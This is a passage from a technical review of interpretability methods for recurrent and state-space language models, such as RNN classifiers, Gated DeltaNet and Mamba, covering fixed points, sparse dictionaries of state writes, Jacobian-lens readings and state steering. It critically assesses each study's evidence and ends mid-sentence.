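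Aitken's rule predicts six dimensions for seven classes. The networks often needed fewer to explain 95% of the variance. For example, a GRU needed four and an LSTM needed five, with 20 units each. Some intents, such as playing music and adding a song to a playlist, may share vocabulary, which would reduce the number of totals needed. One could test this explanation with Aitken's word counts.

Surprisingly, a GRU with 16 units had only three stable fixed points and four saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. The final states of the test sentences still formed seven distinct groups, one for each intent, so at least four groups had no stable fixed point of their own.

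Text length may explain this difference. A review may end 100 words after its most important sentence, so the network has to hold its running total until then. A request often has fewer than ten words, and the state only has to be in the right region when the sentence ends. If so, adding blank tokens to the requests should make the network confuse some of the intents, because the state would move towards one of the few stable points.

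The second dataset, ATIS, contains questions about flights, and about 74% of its examples belong to one intent. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of examples correctly across the 16 intents tested, but it did badly on rare intents. To find out why, the researchers measured separation and alignment for each intent. Separation ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when an intent's final states lie close together and far from those of other intents. Alignment is high when an intent's output weights point towards the centre of its final states. F1 combines the share of an intent's sentences that the GRU found with the share of its guesses for that intent that were right.

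| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | Separation | Alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

For flight numbers, the GRU grouped the sentences fairly well, but its output weights pointed in the wrong direction. For meals, both the grouping and the output weights failed. Separating these faults is more useful than listing F1 scores, because they might need different repairs. Retraining the output weights could help with flight numbers but probably not with meals.

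The diagnoses of rare intents are based on only a few sentences. Separation and alignment describe only where an intent's own sentences end up, so they look good even when the model wrongly assigns other sentences to that intent. For example, the GRU classified all three quantity sentences correctly but put five other sentences in the same class.

### The case for describing the whole state

Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM as it processed a review, but could not interpret the curves. They argue that researchers should interpret the entire hidden state instead, since even units that are easy to interpret can be misleading. They cite Morcos's finding that such units are no more important than others.

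The two-unit example supports them. Someone who recorded only the immediate response to the word would credit unit 1 and ignore unit 2, although both units later store the word equally. Using an expected response would lead to the same mistake, because it also measures the change at a single word. It would also give full weight to changes that fade within a few tokens.

But the method reduces the whole state to a few directions that an analyst has to choose, and the directions with the largest variance are not always the most important. The effects of "not" and "extremely" did not appear in the top two principal components. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them only by looking for changes in the GRU's response to later words. In Gulordava's LSTM, the two number units are in a layer of 650, so a plot of the main components could easily miss them, even though the model needs them for difficult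 sentences.

A direction can also coincide with a single unit, as it nearly does for the sentiment neuron. The two descriptions then agree, and fixed-point analysis would also explain how the unit keeps its value.

### From classifiers to language models

All the networks in these studies are classifiers trained on one task. A sentiment classifier can discard everything except the sentiment and a few recent modifiers, which may be why its state is so simple. A language model has to predict each next token, so it may need to track the subject's grammatical number, an open quotation mark and the topic at the same time. Its state should vary along many more directions, and two or three principal components may leave out most of what matters for prediction.

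Zero input is also a less natural starting point for a language model than for a sentiment classifier. Most words are neutral to a sentiment classifier, so its state stays near the fixed points for much of a review. Few words are neutral to a language model, since even "the", which carries no sentiment, makes a noun or an adjective much more likely to come next. A language model's state may therefore rarely be near a fixed point.

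Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that a running total alone cannot solve language modelling, but suggest that it may be part of the solution. One could test this by finding a slow direction in a trained language model, moving the state along it partway through a document, and checking whether only the expected predictions change.

In newer recurrent layers, part of this analysis is easier. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the eigenvalues of a state-space model's update are explicit in its design, so there is no need to search for fixed points and linearise around them. In Mamba, each entry of the state has its own decay factor:

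λ(t) = exp(Δ(t) a)

The number a is negative and fixed after training, while the timestep Δ(t) depends on the current token. This explains why descriptions of Mamba seem to conflict. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) lists the matrix A as input-dependent, while *Mamba Modulation* (2025) treats A as fixed and the timestep as variable. In both descriptions, the factor that multiplies the state changes with the input.

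The fixed part alone can therefore be misleading. If a is −1, a timestep of 0.001 gives a factor of 0.999, and a timestep of 0.1 gives about 0.905. Applied at every token, these factors give time constants of 1,000 and 10 tokens. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) likewise distinguishes between the timescales available from A and those of the complete Mamba block, which also contains other transformations.

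*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports that layers differ in how long their fixed eigenvalues let them retain information. Layers 16 and 17, which were useful for predicting how long people take to read a word, also had distinctive eigenvalues. But an eigenvalue shows how long an entry can hold information, not what the information is. In the Yelp LSTM, the researchers could interpret the slow direction because they also measured how positive and negative words moved the state along it.

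A running total needs a decay factor near 1, but tracking whether a switch has been flipped an odd or even number of times is easiest with a factor of −1, which reverses the sign of the stored value at each flip. Mamba's factors are always positive, and *Mamba Modulation* cites research showing that negative eigenvalues are important for such tasks.

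## What a single token writes into a matrix state

The content of a matrix state comes from what each token adds to it. In Gated DeltaNet, each addition, or write, has the same simple form. Young used this form to build a dictionary of recurring writes.

### One key and one value

*SPARE* (2026) and *STEPQuant* (2026), two papers on storing the state in less memory, arrange the Gated DeltaNet update so that its steps are easier to follow:

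S(t) = α S(t−1) + β k (v − u)ᵀ, where u = α S(t−1)ᵀ k

Here u is the value already stored under the new key k, after the forget gate has shrunk the state. The layer moves this stored value towards the new value v, and β sets how far.

Suppose the state has rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), α and β are both 0.5, and a token arrives with key (1, 0) and value (6, 2). The layer first multiplies the state by α, which gives rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The key then selects the top row, (2, 0), and subtracting this from the new value gives (4, 2). The layer adds β times this difference, (2, 1), to the top row, so the new rows are (4, 1) and (0, 1).

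In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) designed the rule to combine two ways of forgetting. Mamba-2 can only fade everything in a head at the same rate. The older DeltaNet can replace the value for one key, but can't clear the memory quickly when the subject changes. Gated DeltaNet can fade the whole memory and replace single values, but it uses the same β to control erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls them separately.

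Apart from the decay, each token changes the state by the outer product of one key and one vector of values. For example, a key of (1, 2) and values of (3, 5) give a matrix with rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). Every row is a multiple of the vector of values, so the matrix has rank 1. In Qwen3.5, keys and values have 128 coordinates each, so 256 numbers specify the change to all 16,384 entries of a head's state.

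The state usually has a higher rank because it combines many writes with different keys. It can keep at most 128 keys fully separate, and Yang and colleagues point out that a longer text must cause collisions. An analyst can't generally recover the individual writes from the final matrix alone, which is a reason to study them as they happen.

### A dictionary for matrices

A sparse autoencoder is a model that rebuilds a network's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard form for an activation vector x:

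f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + d

W and D are learned matrices, and b and d are learned intercepts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coefficient in f belongs to one dictionary entry, which is a column of D, and the entry "fires" when its coefficient is above zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector x̂ close to x while keeping most coefficients at zero. One way to keep them at zero is to penalise large coefficients. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps only the K largest coefficients when rebuilding activations from GPT-4.

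The dictionary usually has more entries than x has coordinates. For example, if the entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), we can write the vector (2, 2) as 2 times the third entry. Without the third entry, we would have to use both of the others.

Most sparse autoencoders for language models work on the residual stream, so their entries are vectors. These entries can't replace a write, because a write is a matrix. One could flatten the matrix state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on it. That autoencoder's entries would fit back into the state, but one entry could mix many writes with different keys.

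In WriteSAE, each entry is instead the product of two learned vectors, a bᵀ, and therefore has rank 1. The vector a acts as the key and b as the value. Young trained these dictionaries on states that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced while processing up to 5,000 web passages. Each head's dictionary has 2,048 entries, of which at most 32 are active at a time. In head 4 of layer 9, which Young studied most closely, only 316 entries were in use after training.

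The training data are accumulated states rather than individual writes, so an entry's coefficient at a token depends on everything the state holds at that point, including what earlier tokens wrote. This does not determine whether an entry can stand in for the latest write.

### Replacing a write

Young ran the model to a position where at least one entry fires and chose the entry with the largest coefficient. Young then removed the token's own write, β k vᵀ, from the state, inserted the entry multiplied by its coefficient, and let the model continue. One control run deleted the write without replacing it, and another replaced it with a random rank-1 matrix with the same coefficient. Every run kept the erasure of the old value, so deleting the write left the layer with less of the old value and none of the new one.

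The table shows the median KL divergence of the altered predictions from the original ones, in head 4 of three layers.

| Layer | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry | Learned entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned entry was closer to the original predictions than deletion was at 92.4% of all 4,851 positions. The layer 9 positions come from a small pool of selected entries. A wider, more representative test of 87 entries from the same head averaged 89.8%. The other heads in layer 9 gave similar results, and in Mamba-2-370M the learned entry was closer at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

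A replacement can do better than deletion and still often change the model's prediction. In the wider test, the model's most likely next token changed at about 42% of positions with a typical learned entry, compared with 70% or slightly less after deletion. The absolute size of the effects is also uncertain. The table gives a median of 0.40, but Young also reports medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual entries at the same head. The two sets of figures can't come from the same measurements, because if at least half of each entry's results were 0.0007 or lower, at least half of the pooled results would be too.

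It is also unclear why the entries work. Young compared each one with the writes at the positions where it fired, using the cosine, which is 1 for matrices pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the main head, 222 entries had an average cosine of 0.26, and the other 94 were almost perpendicular to the writes, so they can hardly be restoring the writes' content. Yet entries from this group of 94 beat deletion 89.0% of the time, not significantly less than the 91.4% for the other group.

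Young also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the flattened state, took the strongest rank-1 pattern in its reconstruction of the state, and inserted that instead. On Qwen3.5-0.8B this beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, against 91.25% for WriteSAE. This pattern summarises a state that many tokens built up, so the benefit may come partly from strengthening what the state already contains. Inserting the real write of another token from the same passage would be a useful control. If this also beat deletion about 90% of the time, the test would show little about the particular token.

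The result also means that the special form of the entries was not needed to pass this test on Qwen3.5-0.8B. On Mamba-2, WriteSAE beat the flattened version in the same comparison, 82.85% to 76.30%. Young attributes the difference between the models to the kind of write, describing Mamba-2's as diagonal. But in Yang and colleagues' formulation, Mamba-2's update is also a product of a value and a key, so the rank of the write may not explain the difference.

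Elsewhere, replacement failed. On Qwen3.5-4B, the learned entry beat deletion only 48% of the time, about what chance would give, even though the dictionary rebuilt the states accurately. In a DeltaNet model without a forget gate, a handful of entries matched the writes almost perfectly (median cosine 0.997), but replacement did no better than chance.

### Three entries

Young describes several entries from the main head by the texts in which they fire most strongly. Entry 1335 fires on 5.24% of all tokens, most strongly at delimiters next to the numbers in a list. Entry 53 fires on pieces of a newly introduced proper name that the tokenizer has split into several tokens. Entry 63 fires as a factual statement continues.

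The first two descriptions are specific enough to check by labelling new text, as with the quotation cell in Karpathy's LSTM. "Factual" is harder to check because people would first have to agree on which spans count as factual.

For each entry, Young also lists a head elsewhere in the model that appears to read the entry's write. For entry 53, this head is in layer 5. But the entry belongs to layer 9, and information in a single pass through the text moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The head in layer 5 can't have read that write, so the link must be a correlation, perhaps because both layers respond to new names.

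The entries also depend heavily on chance in training. When Young retrained the dictionary for the same language model with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of entries had a close match (a cosine above 0.9). By contrast, Donnelly and Roegiest found a similar sentiment unit even after retraining the language model itself. The proportions of Young's entries that do and don't resemble writes were fairly stable across seeds, but they don't show what the entries respond to.

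### The effect on a later token's score

To predict what a write will do, Young follows a small addition a bᵀ through the rest of the text. Later tokens add the same writes whether or not the addition is present, so these cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. The difference shrinks with each forget gate until a query q reads it. The formula for the change in a candidate token's score is

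change in score ≈ G × (a · q) × (b · e)

G is the product of the forget gates between the addition and the reading. The first inner product measures how well the query matches the key part of the addition. The second measures how well the value part matches the candidate's output embedding e, the vector of weights the model uses to compute that candidate's score.

If ten tokens follow, each with a forget gate of 0.9, G is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With inner products of 2 and 1.5, the score rises by about 1.05 for each unit written. That increase would nearly triple the candidate's odds against any token whose score did not change.

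The formula leaves out the effect of later keys, which erase part of the addition if they overlap with a, so it works best when they don't. The head's output also passes through the remaining layers before it affects the scores, and the formula assumes that these layers change only the size of the effect.

The formula's median R² (the share of variation it explains) is 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Young states that the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes fitting G by least squares, with a separate number for each combination of prompt, entry and candidate token, so the close fit may mostly show that a larger addition has a proportionally larger effect. The fit is also close only for the most likely tokens, and R² was about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

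In a separate, harder test of the idea, Young used the output weights to calculate a direction that should raise a chosen token's score, and wrote it into the state at one position. The score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials. The size of the change was much less predictable, with a correlation of only 0.16 and an R² of −0.06. A negative R² means that guessing the average change every time would have been more accurate.

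Young then used this method to steer generation, writing the chosen direction at three consecutive positions and at three times the size of the model's own write. The model generated 20 tokens.

| Target token's original rank | Appears without the edit | Appears with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 33.3% | 100% |
| About 17,000 or lower, in three groups | 0% | 0% |

The 300 trials in the first row come from only 30 prompts. Writing at six times the normal size worked less well than writing at three times, which Young attributes to damage to the rest of the generation. The experiment shows that a change to one head's state can influence which words the model produces. It doesn't test the dictionary, because the direction comes from the model's output weights rather than from a learned entry.

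Young deleted the writes of dictionary entry 412 and found that the probability of a token for "space" fell most. At 150 positions where the entry fired, deletion lowered that probability by a median of about 11%. But the token's median rank was already about 68,000, so the change would almost never affect what the model writes.

The formula failed on Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, with a slightly negative R² on both. The generation edit also had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

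### From writes to a sentence

For the list item "1. Marguerite lives in Oslo", an inventory of writes might show the delimiter entry firing at the full stop after "1" and the name entry firing on the later pieces of "Marguerite". This labels the tokens but doesn't connect Marguerite with Oslo. To find out whether the name's write helps the model answer "Where does Marguerite live?", an analyst would have to trace that write through the later gates and keys to the query that reads it.

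An experiment on sentence boundaries comes closest to linking the entries with a property of whole sentences. Young applied dictionaries trained on the 0.8B model to layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. In each of the layer's 32 heads, Young selected the ten entries most active at sentence boundaries relative to other tokens and increased their coefficients while the model generated text.

| Increase, relative to normal activity at boundaries | Line breaks per 400 tokens |
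|---|---|
| None | 16.8 |
| 2 times | 12.7 |
| 5 times | 11.2 |
| 10 times | 13.4 |
| Random entries, 10 times | 19.0 |

The reduction in line breaks at the middle strength was statistically significant across 40 prompts, even after correcting for the choice of strength. Changing random entries increased line breaks, so the effect depends on which entries the experimenter changes. However, someone who knew only that the entries are active at sentence boundaries could just as easily have expected strengthening them to increase line breaks. Young reports the number of paragraphs and word length, but not the number or length of sentences, which would have been the most direct measures.

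A similar attempt with proper nouns in one head of layer 12 had no effect. The selected entries were only slightly more active on proper nouns than on other tokens.

Single writes may also be too small a unit to explain what happens in a sentence. In 20 passages, deleting every write at the positions where write-like entries fired in the main head made the correct text harder to predict by only 0.005 bits per token. Other heads and layers can presumably supply most of what that head would have provided.

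Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found a clearer role for the recurrent state by studying layers in groups. They gave hybrid models eight pairs such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer looks up the answer, and the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determine which pair it looks up. When they copied these three layers' output at the final position from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model gave the first key's value in 99 of 100 cases. Copying the output of other groups of recurrent layers never did this. Copying the three layers' recurrent state also redirected the answer.

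The state carries the subject of the question forward to the point where the model answers. Zeng and colleagues report that removing or transplanting a single recurrent layer had little effect, except for removing the first one. An analyst who changes one write in one head could therefore miss the mechanism. The task is artificial, but its prompts differ only in the key, so the result shows both what information is carried and where it is stored.

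### Dictionaries and influence scores for Mamba

For *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream halfway through Mamba-130m's layers. They compared its entries with those of an existing dictionary for Pythia-70m, a small transformer, on 10 million Wikipedia tokens. For each Mamba entry, they found the Pythia entry with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.

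Nagaraj and colleagues conclude that 99.98% of the Mamba entries align strongly with a Pythia entry. But they set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Even the best pair, at 0.41, disagreed on more than half of the tokens where either entry fired. Two entries that each fired on a random 55% of tokens would score about 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random baseline, and without one the 99.98% figure is little evidence that the models learn the same concepts. They cite *Towards Universality* (2024), which used correlations and also found broad alignment between Mamba and Pythia.

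Of the few Mamba entries without a close match, one fires at the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles and another fires at slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that such entries trigger a reset of the recurrent state, but their dictionary describes the residual stream, so it can't show what happens to the state. One could test this by measuring whether Mamba's decay factors fall at these tokens and whether removing the entry from the residual stream prevents the fall.

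*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* measures how strongly each token could affect a Mamba layer, without identifying what the token stores. Its Influence Score adds up the size of the effect that a unit change in a token's input would have on the layer's output at that token and all later ones. If every decay factor is 0.9 and B and C are 1, a token followed by three others scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4, while the last token scores 1. (The paper's printed formula leaves out one decay step.)

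Earlier tokens tend to score higher simply because more tokens follow them. In the three Mamba models studied, the prompt scored higher than the text generated after it. The paper interprets this as the models recognising the prompt as the main driver of the output, but the way the score is calculated could produce the same result.

The study also reports that content words have more influence than function words. This finding covers only one of the three models in the abstract, but all three in the results section. The test compared average scores for different prompts, including strings of function words such as "The of and the for", so it doesn't isolate the influence of individual words in normal sentences.

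Young's formula applies to one candidate token and includes the query that reads the write. The Influence Score sums effects on all later outputs regardless of direction, so a token that makes a word more likely can have the same score as one that makes it less likely. The study includes no intervention to test the scores. Deleting one token's write at a time and measuring the KL divergence of the later predictions would show whether tokens with high scores have more influence.

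## Reading concepts from Mamba's recurrent state

An influence score measures how strongly a token can affect later outputs, but not what the state contains after many tokens have updated it. One way to describe the state's contents is to list the words it makes the model more likely to produce. This list covers the whole state at once and doesn't require interpreting units or dictionary entries.

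### From next-word guesses to lenses

In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019) built a tool for interpreting the internal states of LSTMs. They trained a two-layer language model with 300 units per layer on the Penn Treebank, then trained a separate linear classifier to predict the next word from each of 17 vectors inside it, including the gates, cell states and hidden states. The tool draws each vector as a small bar chart of likely next words, coloured by part of speech, so users can compare vectors that have quite different roles.

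In one example, the LSTM reads "she" after a quotation. The part of the second layer's old cell state that the forget gate keeps still points to a noun. After the LSTM adds its update for "she", the cell state points to a verb.

The classifier for the second layer's hidden state had a perplexity of 70, close to the LSTM's own 66.5. The classifier for the same layer's cell state had a perplexity several orders of magnitude higher. Sawatzky and colleagues explain that the cell state holds information for later words, and that the output gate selects what matters for the next one. This is plausible, but the high perplexity also suggests that the classifier was badly fitted, because giving all 14,787 words in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of 14,787, only about 200 times higher than 70.

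The logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no training. It multiplies a residual stream vector from a middle layer by the model's output weights, as if the vector came from the last layer. As *U-Space* (2026) points out, this assumes that the remaining layers change nothing. The tuned lens (2023) instead learns a map for each layer that brings the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

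A drawback of that training goal is that tuned lenses can skip intermediate concepts, as Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. If a model uses "Seattle" to arrive at "Canada", a very good tuned lens might show "Canada" early and never show "Seattle".

Researchers developed these lenses on transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested tuned lenses on recurrent models. They also tested activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. In Wang and Reid's summary, some transformer methods transfer and can benefit from the compressed state. Wang and Reid then read the recurrent state itself.

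### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. It measures how a small change in an internal vector changes the model's final activations, and averages this over many texts:

J = E[∂z / ∂h]

Here h is the internal vector at one token, and z is the sum of the last layer's activations at that token and all later ones. An analyst reads a vector by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's final normalisation and output weights.

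Suppose the final activations have two coordinates, the output weights are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Seattle", and the internal vector is (1, 0). The logit lens gives "Paris". But suppose that raising the vector's first coordinate by 1 raises the final "Seattle" coordinate by 1.0 in one text and 0.6 in another, and raises the final "Paris" coordinate by 0.1 in both. The average increases are 0.8 for "Seattle" and 0.1 for "Paris", so the Jacobian lens gives "Seattle".

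*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the result as the output an activation tends to produce across contexts, rather than in one particular context. But an average can be a poor guide to any single context. Wang and Reid computed the derivatives in Mamba-2's residual stream at 200 positions, each in a different text. The average cosine between pairs was 0.03 in the first layer, 0.16 halfway through the model and 0.54 near the end. The first-layer derivatives therefore had little overall resemblance, but they tended to affect the same parts of the final activations. 16 shared directions there accounted for 66% of the derivatives' squared size, compared with about 0.6% for random directions. These derivatives cover only the effect on the same token, so they are not exactly what the lens averages.

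A recurrent state can affect the final activations through the layer's current output and through later states. The effects through later states add up from token to token, as they do in the Influence Score. Wang and Reid fitted one lens that includes both routes and another that includes only the current output. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the lens with both routes.

They fitted each lens on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens and left out the first 16 positions, so each lens covers effects on at most 110 later tokens. The models were Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, with just under three billion parameters each, and two versions of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion.

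### Finding a concept the text never mentions

To test the lenses, Wang and Reid used six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that is not the answer. In (2 + 3) × 4, for example, the concept would be 5. They recorded the concept's best rank in the lens's word list across the layers they read. A concept scores 1 if it ranks first in any layer, about 0.5 if its best rank is tenth, and 0 if it never reaches the top 100.

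The table gives the average scores for Mamba-2. The combined reading scales the residual and state readings to the same length and adds them. Wang and Reid made the scrambled versions by putting the state's coordinates in the wrong order before applying the lens.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Residual and scrambled state | Scrambled state alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 | 0.021 |
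| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 | 0.049 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 | 0.040 |

The state scored higher than the residual stream on every task. The scrambled state did badly, so the state's higher scores do not come merely from having many coordinates and 63 layers to choose from. On multihop questions, the combined reading was much better than either part alone.

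The size of the state's advantage depends on which lens is used to read the residual stream. On order of operations, the older logit lens scored 0.647 on the residual stream and the tuned lens 0.666, both well above the Jacobian lens. The state's lead is 0.34 over the Jacobian lens but only 0.13 over the tuned lens. Adding a scrambled state to the residual reading also raised the score on four of the six tasks. For poetry, the gain was about three quarters of that from adding the real state. Noise may displace words that dominate the residual reading, so that other words can rank highly in at least one layer.

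The typo result is weaker evidence about memory than the other results. Wang and Reid read the state after the current token had updated it. When they read it before that update, the overall pattern was the same except on typo correction, where the last token itself writes the correction into the state.

In the other three Mamba models, the better of the two state lenses for each task beat the residual lens on four or five of the six tasks. Adding the state to the residual reading helped on at least five tasks in every model.

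Wang and Reid also checked whether the concepts lie along the directions that most affect the final activations. The residual and state lenses share many of these directions. Keeping only 16 shared directions per layer in the combined reading of Mamba-2 lowered the multihop score from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing only those 16 lowered it to 0.643. A summary of the strongest directions would have missed most of the concepts, much as the main components of the Yelp GRU's state missed the effect of "not".

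### Following "Seattle" through a question

One multihop prompt is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". Mamba-2 correctly answers Canada. The intermediate concept is Seattle, which does not appear in the prompt.

"Seattle" appeared in the output of both lenses at the end of "Needle". In layer 28, the state lens ranked it first at every later token in the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" was outside the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. Someone who looked only at the residual stream would have concluded that the model lost the information about the city and later recovered it.

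The recurrent state may contain "Seattle" without the model needing it for the answer. The question requires the state of Washington, and a model could connect the Space Needle with Washington directly. "Seattle" might then be in the recurrent state only because the landmark's name suggests it. Removing "Seattle" from the recurrent state after "Needle" and measuring the probability of "Canada" would help to show whether the model uses "Seattle" to reach the answer.

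Concepts do not always persist this way. When Mamba-2 was asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end but never reached the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 still gave the correct answer, 5.

### What remains of an 80-word list

To measure how much a state usually retains, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. A typical list has 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. After each word, they counted how many of the words read so far appeared among the state lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. In Pythia, a transformer of similar size to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, the residual stream averaged 2.1 words.

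The comparison with Pythia does not show that Mamba retains more, because a transformer keeps earlier words in its attention records, which the lens did not read. The count also depends heavily on the method. Mamba-1's count rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when Wang and Reid read all 63 layers instead of a small selection. With another method, which rebuilds the lens's reading from up to 25 word directions, the count was 18.7 words in Mamba-1 and 18.6 in Mamba-2.

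The saved top-five results record only how many words were readable, not which ones, so they also don't show how old the surviving words are. If seven words are readable near the end of the list, they might include the first country or all be recent cities. Counting readable words by their distance from the current position would settle this. Counting unlisted names from the same four categories would also help, since cities in general might be readable from the state.

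The models never had to recall the list, so the experiment measures what the lens can read and not what the model can report.

### Does changing the state change the answer?

A readable concept that persists may still not affect the output. Wang and Reid therefore edited the concepts, using the direction the lens assigns to each word. In the simpler test, they tried to change a model's answer to "Name a country" from "Canada" to "Brazil".

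The original method exchanges the amounts of the two concepts. This can work in the wrong direction. If the state has −0.4 along the "Canada" direction and −0.1 along the "Brazil" direction, the exchange lowers "Brazil" to −0.4. Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, always moves the state from the old concept towards the new one:

new state = x + |x · a| (b − a)

Here x is the old state, and a and b are the directions for the old and new concepts. If a and b are perpendicular, this edit raises "Brazil" from −0.1 to 0.3 and lowers "Canada" from −0.4 to −0.8.

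The edits were made at every token of the prompt, in layers from the middle half of the model. When only the state was edited, exchange put the new concept among the five most likely next words in at most 7% of cases, while guarded steering did so in 65% to 91%. Random edits of the same size almost never succeeded. Guarded edits can be larger than exchanges, which may explain some of the difference between the two methods. In Mamba-2, much smaller guarded edits succeeded in only 49 of 335 cases, but they improved the new concept's rank in 332.

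In the harder test, the answer depends on the edited concept. For example, in a prompt about animals' noses, changing "elephant" to "snake" should make the model answer "tongue". The table shows the results of guarded steering on both tests. Nemotron is NVIDIA's hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers.

| | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concept in the top five, state edited | 65% | 77% | 91% | 79% |
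| New concept in the top five, state and residual edited | 96% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct new answer, state edited | 1 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 16 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Correct new answer, state and residual edited | 4 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Edited concept instead of the answer, state and residual edited | 55 of 90 | 37 of 90 | 74 of 90 | 73 of 90 |

Steering could make a model say a word, but it rarely made the model use that word to work out an answer. When both the state and the residual stream were edited, the model usually output the edited concept itself. In the elephant example, Mamba-3 answered "tongue" when only the state was edited and "snake" when both were.

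The models scored low on the harder test partly because they didn't know many of the answers. Before any edit, they answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 questions correctly, and they may not have known the new answers either. Given this limit, Mamba-3's 16 successes are a fairly strong result. It would have got one of them without the edit, and random edits also produced one success.

The evidence of this kind was much weaker for Mamba-2, although the lens read its state well. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten readable directions from the state at each position in the middle layers, Mamba-2 still gave all 37 of the answers it had got right before. The experiment gives no evidence that the model needed what the lens read, but the same information may also have been in the residual stream or in directions they did not remove.

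In another test, Wang and Reid used the lens that includes only the current output. They inserted a word such as "lightning" into the state and asked the model what the inserted thought was. The prompt already included the start of an answer saying that the model had detected a thought, so the model only had to fill in the word. Mamba-3 named the word in 49 of 101 trials, Nemotron in 93 of 99, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none.

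### A stored table that looks like noise

The lens lists words but does not show how the state connects them. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) studied these connections with an artificial recall task. A model reads pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and must later answer "7" when it sees "C".

They first reduced Mamba to a single layer without gates, decay or nonlinear functions. The layer's state is a sum of products of values and keys, like the writes to a matrix state described earlier. In an ideal version, the state is a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, containing a 1 for each stored pair and 0 elsewhere. With 1,024 words, the table has over a million entries.

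A trained model has to give each word a key vector with far fewer dimensions, and it makes the vectors of different words nearly perpendicular. Suppose all the key vectors have length 1 and those for A and C have an inner product of 0.1. A query for C then returns the full value stored for C plus a tenth of the value stored for A. The correct value stands out as long as the state does not contain too many key-value pairs.

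The trained model's state looked random when Koren and colleagues plotted it. They then multiplied it on both sides by matrices computed from the model's weights. These matrices translate rows and columns back into words, and the product was a close copy of the original table. The researchers compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores items at scrambled addresses but still allows fast lookup.

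This reading preserves the link between each key and its value, which the Jacobian lens would probably lose. The result of querying the table depends on the key, but the Jacobian lens averages over whatever the model looked up in the fitting texts. Applied to such a table, it might show that 6, 3 and 7 are in the state, but not that 7 belongs to C.

Koren and colleagues also derived a formula for how often recall succeeds:

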